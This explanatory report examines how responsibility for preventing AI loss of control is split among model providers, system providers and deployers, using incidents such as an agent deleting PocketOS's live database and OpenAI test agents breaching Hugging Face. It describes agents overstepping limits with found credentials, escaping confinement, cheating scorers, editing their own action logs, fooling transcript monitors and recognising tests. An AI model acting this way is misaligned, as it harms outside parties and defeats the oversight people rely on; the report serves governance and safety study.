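# Responsibility for AI loss of control: model providers and deployers

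## What is loss of control, and which parties are involved?

In AI safety research, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Responsibility for preventing it is hard to assign because several organisations are usually involved in a single system: the company that trained the underlying model, often a second company that built a product on it, and the organisation that uses the product. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have begun to write duties about loss of control into statutes and official codes, so far mainly for companies that train the models.

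AI agents have made the question more pressing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes them as systems that pursue complex goals by acting independently, with only limited human oversight. For example, a furniture wholesaler might hand its bookkeeping to an agent that reads incoming invoices, matches them against the bank statement, posts the entries and pays suppliers up to a set amount. On most days, nobody watches it do this.

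### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. It focuses on systems that actively undermine human control and sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which a society relies on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens.

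A loss-of-control scenario has three conditions. The system must be able to undermine control, for instance by hiding its actions from monitoring software, carrying out long plans unaided or copying itself to other computers. It must have a propensity to use those abilities harmfully. And people must have put it in a setting that gives it room to act. The relevant features of the setting include how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI system can act through, and which actions it is authorised to take. For example, a system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to undermine control that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

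Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. A short test would show whether the wholesaler's agent can add a new payee and send it money. Whether it would do so unasked, for example to make the month's books balance, is a matter of propensity, and a year of uneventful bookkeeping does not settle that question. Harmful propensities often come from misalignment, meaning that a model's goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but differed from the one the researchers intended.

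A model's capability and propensity come largely from training. The setting in which it operates is created by people who may never meet those who trained it, and this division is the main reason responsibility is disputed.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some regard even human extinction as a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about future capabilities, propensities and deployment. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would permit loss of control. In July, Casper and Mindermann (2026) also judged in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that current capabilities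 were insufficient for loss of control, but they cite the first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, so their statement is not newer evidence. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so any such assessment goes out of date quickly.

### Smaller failures, plain mistakes and misuse

A control failure occurs when an AI system acts against its instructions or exceeds its permitted limits, and people then stop it. For example, the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent might raise its own payment limit to clear a backlog, and a clerk might notice and switch it off.

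Whether such events count as loss of control depends on the definition. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that provide general-purpose models, covers the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that this is much wider than the international definition. A coding agent once wiped a company's entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the Code's wording, but not under the international definition, because people regained control easily. Which incidents a duty "to prevent loss of control" covers could therefore depend heavily on the definition.

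Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control rather than a single threshold. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and falls below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the cost of only 12. The method has two weaknesses. They used the same cost estimate for a scenario's severity and its persistence, so their two-dimensional chart ranks scenarios by cost alone. The least costly of the 12 came to about $30 billion, so none of the scenarios they priced falls into the deviation category, where the deleted database belongs.

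In July 2026, it emerged that an OpenAI agent undergoing security testing had escaped the confinement that separates such tests from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing. The agent then gained higher privileges and moved through the company's internal systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. This control failure fell well short of loss of control, because it was soon over and the two companies could investigate it. But it weakens one reason for reassurance. In February,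 Bengio and colleagues could still write that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of control-undermining behaviour in specific laboratory settings, whereas this test reached a real company's systems.

An agent can do its job badly without being out of control. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Such mistakes are reliability failures, and they become control failures only when the agent exceeds its permissions.

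Misuse is different because a person intends the harm. A clerk who tells the bookkeeping agent to pay a made-up supplier is misusing it. Some cases involve both a human culprit and an agent acting outside its instructions. For example, a fraudster may hide an instruction in the text of an invoice (prompt injection) so that the agent pays out against the wholesaler's wishes. Loss of control can also start as misuse. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free of it.

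### The parties

The model provider is the company that trained the general-purpose model inside the bookkeeping agent and offers that model to others. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 each define such companies in their own way. The system provider is the software company that turned the model into a bookkeeping product. It wrote the agent's standing instructions, connected the model to accounting software and a bank interface, and chose which payments need a person's approval. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that several companies may do this work, one after another or side by side.

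The deployer is the wholesaler. It uses the agent under its own authority, and it chose which accounts to connect and how much checking to do. The individual user is the clerk who types requests and clicks "approve". A cloud host rents out the computers that run the model, the product or both. Outside third parties took no part in any of this but are still affected, like a supplier whose payment goes astray. Hugging Face was one in the July breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service.

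One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trained the models in that test, set them up as agents and ran them, so it was the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. If the wholesaler's own IT department built the bookkeeping agent on a rented model, the wholesaler would be the system provider as well as the deployer.

Authors use "deployer" for different parties, so a reader who assumes one meaning throughout this literature will assign some duties to the wrong company. In the AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the wholesaler. Reed and colleagues use the word for the company that adapts a model for a particular purpose, here the software company. They call the wholesaler the "user", the model provider the "developer" and the outside third party the "recipient". Stix and colleagues at one point write that the EU Code obliges "covered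 deployers" to assess loss of control, although the Code addresses companies that provide models.

### Hosted access and open weights

How the model reaches the deployer affects what the other parties can do. A model consists of its weights, numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers that belong to the provider or a cloud company. The wholesaler sends its invoices there and receives proposed entries and payments back. It never holds the model and cannot alter it, while the company running the model can change it or switch it off. According to *AI in your supply chain*, a digest of academic research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, software developers in AI supply chains leave control of much of the underlying technology to other companies, each of which keeps control of the system it supplies.

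Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented machines, and alter it. Casper and Mindermann estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the capability. They add that people can remove the safeguards fairly easily and that a release is irreversible. If the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent ran on downloaded weights, the model provider might not know that the wholesaler existed.

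### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose the agent sends £40,000 to the wrong company and the money is lost. Asking who was "responsible" may mean asking who had a duty to prevent this. The software company, for example, might have had a duty to build in an approval step for large payments. Such a duty applies before anything goes wrong, and a company can breach it even if no money is lost.

Liability concerns who pays after harm occurs. It often follows from a breach of duty, but a legislature can also make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, accept fault, prevention and benefit as possible grounds for responsibility. On the ground of benefit, a company might owe something simply because it profits from the technology. Reed and colleagues stress that existing law is usually less demanding.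 A business that acts through a human agent or a machine is not liable for everything that goes wrong, and much depends on whether it could foresee the risk and what precautions it took.

Moral blame depends on what particular people knew and chose. It can be slight even when liability is large, as when a careful company pays for a freak accident. It can also be spread thinly over many people, which legal scholars call the problem of many hands. When a dozen teams in four companies each contribute a little to a bad outcome, nobody in particular seems to have caused it. Custers and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that since many parties have some influence, though none has complete control or a complete overview, the law could give several of them overlapping responsibilities where it now leaves a gap.

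### Knowledge and means

*Locating fault for AI harms* (Fraser and Suzor, 2025) argues, in Reed and colleagues' paraphrase, that accountability is coherent only where the responsible party has knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. On this view, it makes sense to hold a party to a duty to prevent loss of control only if that party has both the knowledge and the means to meet it.

In the bookkeeping case, knowledge and control are spread across different parties. The model provider knows the model's limitations and known failure modes, but doesn't know that this copy can pay bills from a particular bank account. The wholesaler knows its suppliers and can cut off the agent's access to the bank, but may never have heard of the failure mode that will cost it money. The cloud host can shut down the machine but doesn't know what runs on it. The supplier has neither knowledge nor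 control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, similarly says that some firms that sell directly to customers, as the software company does, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control.

If the principle is applied too literally, a company could escape a duty by choosing not to look for risks. Knowledge therefore has to include what a party could find out with reasonable effort. The law can also require companies to share what they know, for example by making a model provider disclose test results to its customers. This would help where companies withhold knowledge for commercial reasons, which is one cause of ignorance that Reed and colleagues describe. It would help less where a company has created a risk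 without noticing, and little where the danger arises only when different companies' technologies are combined. If nobody could have foreseen a failure, a strict reading leaves nobody with a duty to prevent it. Reed and colleagues avoid that result by keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible and giving the others duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

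Even a party with both knowledge and means may fail to act. On 27 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face breach became public, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. OpenAI could have halted the test, but its on-call staff decided there was no need to.

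## Which preventive steps are in whose hands?

OpenAI could have halted its June test because it ran every part of the test. Most organisations that use agents have less control. The furniture wholesaler, its software company and the model provider can each take steps against loss of control that the others cannot.

### Nine steps under hosted access

Under hosted access, only the model provider can shape a model's propensities in training. The software company and the wholesaler can report unwanted behavior and ask for a correction, or switch to another provider. The software company can also influence how the trained model behaves, though less than training does, because it writes the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the harness, the program that gives the model its tasks and carries out the actions it requests.

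More parties can test before release, though each tests something different. Only the model provider and those it gives access to can examine an unreleased model. The software company can test the finished product. The wholesaler can run it on last year's invoices before connecting the bank account, although this reveals little about how the agent would behave in rare situations.

The model provider and any cloud company that runs the model for it are responsible for protecting the weights from thieves and, if the model ever became able to copy itself elsewhere, from the model too. The wholesaler can only ask how well they do this.

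Each party sets conditions of access for the next. The model provider chooses its customers and forbids certain uses, the software company does the same with its own customers, and the wholesaler chooses which clerks may use the agent. A provider can also reserve risky capabilities for people it has vetted. In its first statement on the July breach, OpenAI (2026) said it had admitted Hugging Face to a programme through which security teams apply to use its models for cyber defence.

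Tools and credentials determine what an agent can reach. The software company decides whether the product can make payments or only read bank statements. The wholesaler decides whether to connect its account and which login to use, while the bank decides what that login permits. The model provider can publish advice about these decisions, but it doesn't grant any of the access.

Each party that watches an agent sees a different part of what it does. The model provider can inspect requests and replies, including any reasoning the model writes out before it acts (its chain of thought), but does not know which payments are normal for a furniture wholesaler. The software company sees which tools the agent uses. The bank sees the payment orders, and the wholesaler sees what has happened to its money.

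Almost anyone in the chain can stop a run on their own, if somebody notices the problem in time. The wholesaler can cancel the agent's login, the software company can disable the product, the model provider can cut off the service, and a cloud host can shut down the machine.

Only the model provider can withdraw the model from everyone or retrain it. The software company can switch to another model and the wholesaler can cancel its subscription, but the old model would go on working for every other customer.

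Backups limit the damage when the other steps fail. The wholesaler can keep copies of its books, and so can the companies that store its records. A backup restores deleted entries, but it does not bring back money that has left the account or secrets that have leaked.

In the table, "model host" means a cloud company that runs the model. "Data host" means a company that runs the deployer's systems or another service the agent can log in to, such as the bank. The table omits outside third parties because they can guard only their own systems and must ask others to take any other steps.

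| Step | Can take it | Can only ask for it | Cannot affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping propensities in training | Model provider | System provider, deployer | Model host, data host |
| Testing before release | Model provider (the model), system provider (the product), deployer (its own set-up) | System provider and deployer, for tests of the unreleased model | Model host, data host |
| Securing the weights | Model provider, model host | System provider, deployer | Data host |
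| Setting conditions of access | Model provider, system provider and deployer, each for its own users; model host, if it sells access | Nobody | Data host |
| Granting tools and credentials | System provider (which tools), deployer (which accounts), data host (what a credential permits) | Model provider | Model host |
| Watching actions | Model provider, system provider, deployer and data host, each seeing a different part | Nobody | Model host, if it only rents out machines |
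| Stopping a run | All five, though a data host can only shut the agent out of its own service | Nobody | Nobody |
| Withdrawing or retraining the model | Model provider | System provider, deployer | Model host, data host |
| Keeping backups | Deployer, data host; system provider, for data that its product stores | Nobody | Model provider, model host |

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 (on Friday the 24th, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page), a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway stored the database. Anthropic was therefore the model provider, Cursor the system provider, PocketOS the deployer and Railway the data host.

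The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a credential, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single command that deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live data, and Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

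Mason Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane, which was not until Sunday. Crane wrote the post before the recovery and wrongly suspected that Railway might be unable to restore the data, so the post's harshest passages should be read with that in mind.

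This was a control failure and more than a clumsy mistake, because the agent went beyond its task using a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose. It fits the definition badly in one respect, because the damage was complete before anyone could have stopped the agent.

Only Anthropic could have trained the model more firmly to stop and ask when a login fails, and to leave alone any credential it comes across. It is unclear how hard Anthropic had already tried, and Crane left the question of the model's share of responsibility for a later article. Screening the model's output would probably not have helped much, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which did not show whether it was a disposable test volume or held the records of a working business.

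Crane puts a lot of weight on the agent's "confession". When he asked it for an explanation, it listed its safety rules and admitted breaking them. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards, in response to the question. One of the rules it quoted also prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. So the case may be as much an example of a written rule that didn't cover the danger as of an agent that ignored one. Crane's practical conclusion holds either way. He argues that a system prompt is only advisory, and that enforcement has to be built into the credentials and the services that carry out the commands.

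Cursor could have provided that kind of enforcement by requiring a person's approval for any command that destroys data, or by keeping the agent out of files unrelated to its task. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against destructive commands and a mode in which the agent only reads until a person approves its plan. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in that mode in December 2025. But Crane does not say which approval settings PocketOS was using in April. If PocketOS had let the agent run commands without approval, it had given up a check that it controlled.

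Railway had the easiest remedy. Its developer-relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but deletions through the programming interface (API), which agents and scripts use, took effect at once. Railway knew about this difference and had documented it. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, an employee explained it to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that customers could now undo API deletions within 48 hours as well. The change works whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour, and Railway needed no knowledge of AI models to make it.

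The two companies disagree about whether the credential could have been limited. Crane created it to manage web domains, and he writes that Railway didn't warn that it could also delete data and offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replies that narrower credentials existed, down to a single project and environment, but admits that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, the credential allowed far more than its purpose required. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" full permissions, but the agent had found the credential by searching files.

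PocketOS could have kept the credential off the machine where the agent worked, and could have stored a recent backup with a different company. Crane complains that a copy inside the same volume is not a backup. He is right, but his firm could have known about the risk beforehand, because the Railway documentation he quotes says that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway's off-site disaster copies, which it keeps in case of events such as hardware failure, saved the data. Railway says it keeps these whether or not a customer sets up backups.

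The preventive steps a company can take alone depend on which parts of the system it supplies. Replit supplies both a coding agent and the databases behind its customers' apps, and in July 2025 its agent deleted live data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its system for restoring data and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit could make all three changes alone. In the later PocketOS case, Cursor would have had to provide the planning mode and Railway the recovery, and neither company could see the whole set-up.

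### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In the July breach, OpenAI controlled nearly every preventive step, and there was no separate deployer whose settings or credentials might have been at fault. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but most of the damage was done by an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

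OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published the same day, 26 August, give the following sequence:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service. Such notes grew into an unauthorised message board.
- **Late May:** Agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw instances of this and of the message board.
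- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity knocked the internal service out. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and tightened access.
- **7–8 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. A day later agents were on the internet again.
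- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19–21 July:** An alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents. They found the link to Hugging Face on the 20th, and OpenAI made it public on the 21st.

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the breach. The observation in late May is the most troubling because the company already had the information, yet the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant. The law treats a company as one party, but a warning in one team does little good if it never reaches the team that can stop the run.

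Hugging Face noticed the breach first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected and analysed the intrusion, largely with its own AI. Harry Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), in *TIME*, reports that Hugging Face also told the local police about the attack before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data, according to the technical report cited in Emily Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In its first public statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. The team did find the activity on OpenAI's network, but three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

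Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but could not stop them from running. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong covers most of the rows in the table. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training reinforced this habit. Agents then had a strong reason to cheat this way in the ExploitGym test, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. A customer could not have found or corrected any of these problems.

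OpenAI had also left off the system prompt, the harness and the automatic review of risky actions that it uses in products. Some of this was deliberate, because a model that refuses to hack can't show its maximum hacking ability. When OpenAI later measured how readily a model would attack surrounding infrastructure during the same tasks, it found that the product harness and system prompt could cut the tendency more than a hundredfold. This figure is tentative, since OpenAI designed the measurement after the event and describes the experiments as preliminary in its technical report. But even a much smaller effect would mean that a system provider has considerable influence over a model's behaviour without training it.

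The most obvious omission was monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read the chain of thought of many of its internal agents, but did not run it on these tests. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation run on a separate system that the company does not monitor by default. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had since improved the monitors with this incident in mind. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and in June no one did. Under the new rules, staff who receive an alert of the highest severity should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

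Outside evidence covers the agents' conduct but not the missed warnings. OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of what happened in May and June. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Part of that effort went into altering the records of their own actions, so whoever monitors an agent needs records that the agent cannot edit.

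The confinement also failed. OpenAI had described the test environment as highly isolated and blamed a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed. She contrasted it with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Both accounts can be true, and both concern how the environment was isolated, which was OpenAI's choice.

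Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it took steps that no customer could have taken. It stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the research model's family by 23 July and ended all training and use of the model on 25 July. Staff still found one more version from the same family running, and shut it down on 29 July. Even with complete control over its own computers, OpenAI needed ten days from the alert of 19 July to find and switch off every version.

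In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. Testing is one of the provider's main preventive steps, but testing a capable agent can put outsiders at risk, and they have no say in how the provider runs the test.

### Steps with one holder and steps with several

Under hosted access, only the model provider can shape the model's propensities in training, test it before anyone else has it, and withdraw or retrain it for everyone. Securing the weights is also almost entirely the provider's job, since the only other company that might hold them is a cloud company that runs the model. If the provider neglects these steps, its customers can compensate only a little, for example by using a stricter harness.

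Several companies can set conditions of access, control tools and credentials, watch the AI and stop it. Several can also keep backups, but the model provider cannot. This overlap is useful when one company's action is enough. At PocketOS, an enforced approval step in Cursor, a narrower credential or Railway's 48-hour delay would each have prevented the loss or made it easy to undo. But Crane told Leib, "I thought we were protected," and overlap makes that easier to believe because each company can assume that another has taken precautions.

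However, the parties that can take the same preventive step are not interchangeable. Railway could delay every deletion but could not know whether a particular one was a mistake. PocketOS knew what its data was worth but had not understood what its credential could do. More parties can stop a run than can take any other step, but how much stopping it helps depends on how fast the agent does harm. In July the agents were active for weeks, and any of several people at OpenAI could have ended the test. At PocketOS there were only nine seconds to act, so only limits and copies of the data that someone had put in place beforehand could make a difference.

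## Can a deployer find out how a model will behave?

Anyone who sets limits for an agent in advance has to guess what it might do. Before connecting its bank account, the furniture wholesaler wants to know whether the bookkeeping agent will ever pay someone it shouldn't. The wholesaler can watch the agent at work, run trials and read what others have published about the underlying model. These methods usually reveal common faults but often miss rare ones, which may be the most serious.

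### What the wholesaler can see

Under hosted access, the wholesaler sees the invoices it submits and the entries and payments that come back. It also sees the model's tool calls (requests to other software, such as looking up a supplier's bank details) if the software company's product displays them. It never sees the weights or the training data. Access to the chain of thought varies between models and products. Providers of hosted models often return only a summary, which the wholesaler sees only if the software company passes it on.

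A record of actions is still worth having. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents in recent incidents were fairly bad at hiding what they had done and left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces.

Even the full chain of thought can mislead. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure in July and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The model's task was to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In its chain of thought,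 the model kept writing that everything around it was a simulation.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had changed its mind. Its researchers had edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from points partway through the run. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Studies of its internal activations also gave weak evidence that its written statements did not always match its internal state. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. A customer could hardly have made this correction, because it has no access to the activations, and a summary of the reasoning is a poor basis for restarting a run.

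Written reasoning can also make monitoring worse. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a second model that reads transcripts after the event, on these incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it took the talk of a simulation to mean that the activity was acceptable. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about half. With an unreleased research model, however, the monitor raised no alarm from the actions alone, and would have caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A deployer who saw only tool calls might have spotted the first attack but missed the second.

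The chain of thought is also becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which presents the institute's December findings, suggests that this has begun. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

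One of those properties is that models have needed to write out their working to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less anyone can learn from its chain of thought. This also affects deployers who never had the full text, because they depend on the provider's monitoring.

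### How many trials a rare failure needs

The wholesaler can run the agent on old invoices and count the failures. This works well for common faults: if the agent misreads one invoice in 20, a batch of 100 will almost certainly reveal it. Rare faults are much harder to find, and figures from Anthropic's July review can be used to estimate how much harder. The company examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

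If each run independently has the same small probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 23,500, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is about 4%. A wholesaler that tried the agent on 1,000 invoices would therefore have about a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The wholesaler would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, because (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 0.05 when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). If it handles 200 invoices each working day, testing would take about 350 working days, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then.

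By the same formula, *n* runs without a failure do give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. If the agent processes 1,000 invoices without a failure, the wholesaler can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in about 330. That may be good enough if the worst outcome is an entry in the wrong column, but not if the agent could empty the bank account.

Such rare failures matter because agents handle so many tasks. At 200 invoices a day, the wholesaler processes about 50,000 a year. With a failure rate of 1 in 23,500, it should expect about two failures a year and has an 88% chance of at least one. If the software company has 1,000 customers of this size, together they will average eight or nine failures every working day. A company that sees all of this traffic could discover within a day a problem that a single customer might take months to notice, but only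 if it can recognise a failure, and the model provider often can't.

The figure of 1 in 23,500 illustrates the arithmetic, but it is not an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves. Four of the six runs came from the same test and hit the same organisation, so they were hardly independent. Counting incidents instead of runs halves the rate to 1 in 47,000 and doubles the number of trials needed to about 140,000. The runs also differed in model, benchmark, configuration, date and opportunity to do harm, as the website btw.media pointed out.

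The count was also incomplete because Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The large difference between this rate and the July rate comes almost entirely from the choice of which runs to include.

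### Why a rate from one setting transfers poorly

Anthropic studied the behaviour more systematically by running eight of its production models through simulated scenarios. In the first, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text but could do so only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In the second, the model had to complete coding and data tasks that required testing or breaking the boundary of its confinement. The third was a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the results for four of the models.

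| Model | Severely harmful action in the retrieval task | Attempt to leave confinement | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5's results range from 82% to zero, depending on the scenario. The models' ranking also changes. Opus 4.6 did somewhat better than Opus 5 in the retrieval task but much worse in the confinement tasks. Anthropic warns against treating the percentages as real-world rates, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

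The wording of the instructions also matters. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the basic prompt, models cheated in 37.1% of the runs they passed, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. These cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs under that prompt, whereas an earlier audit by the US standards institute NIST found cheating in 0.3% of all logs from the Cybench benchmark.

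Stricter prompts reduced the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under a prompt meant to prevent cheating, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. So if the software company adds a firm rule to the bookkeeping agent's system prompt, it has to test the result with the model it uses.

Other agents can also affect how often a model cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When they saw the cheat accepted, 94% went on to cheat themselves. When an AI reviewer rejected it, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A wholesaler that tests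 one bookkeeping agent and later runs ten that share notes is therefore using the same model in conditions it hasn't tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Trials are also less reliable if the model can distinguish them from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model may behave well in trials and worse in real use.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits Needham and colleagues with introducing the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near US levels in a few months.

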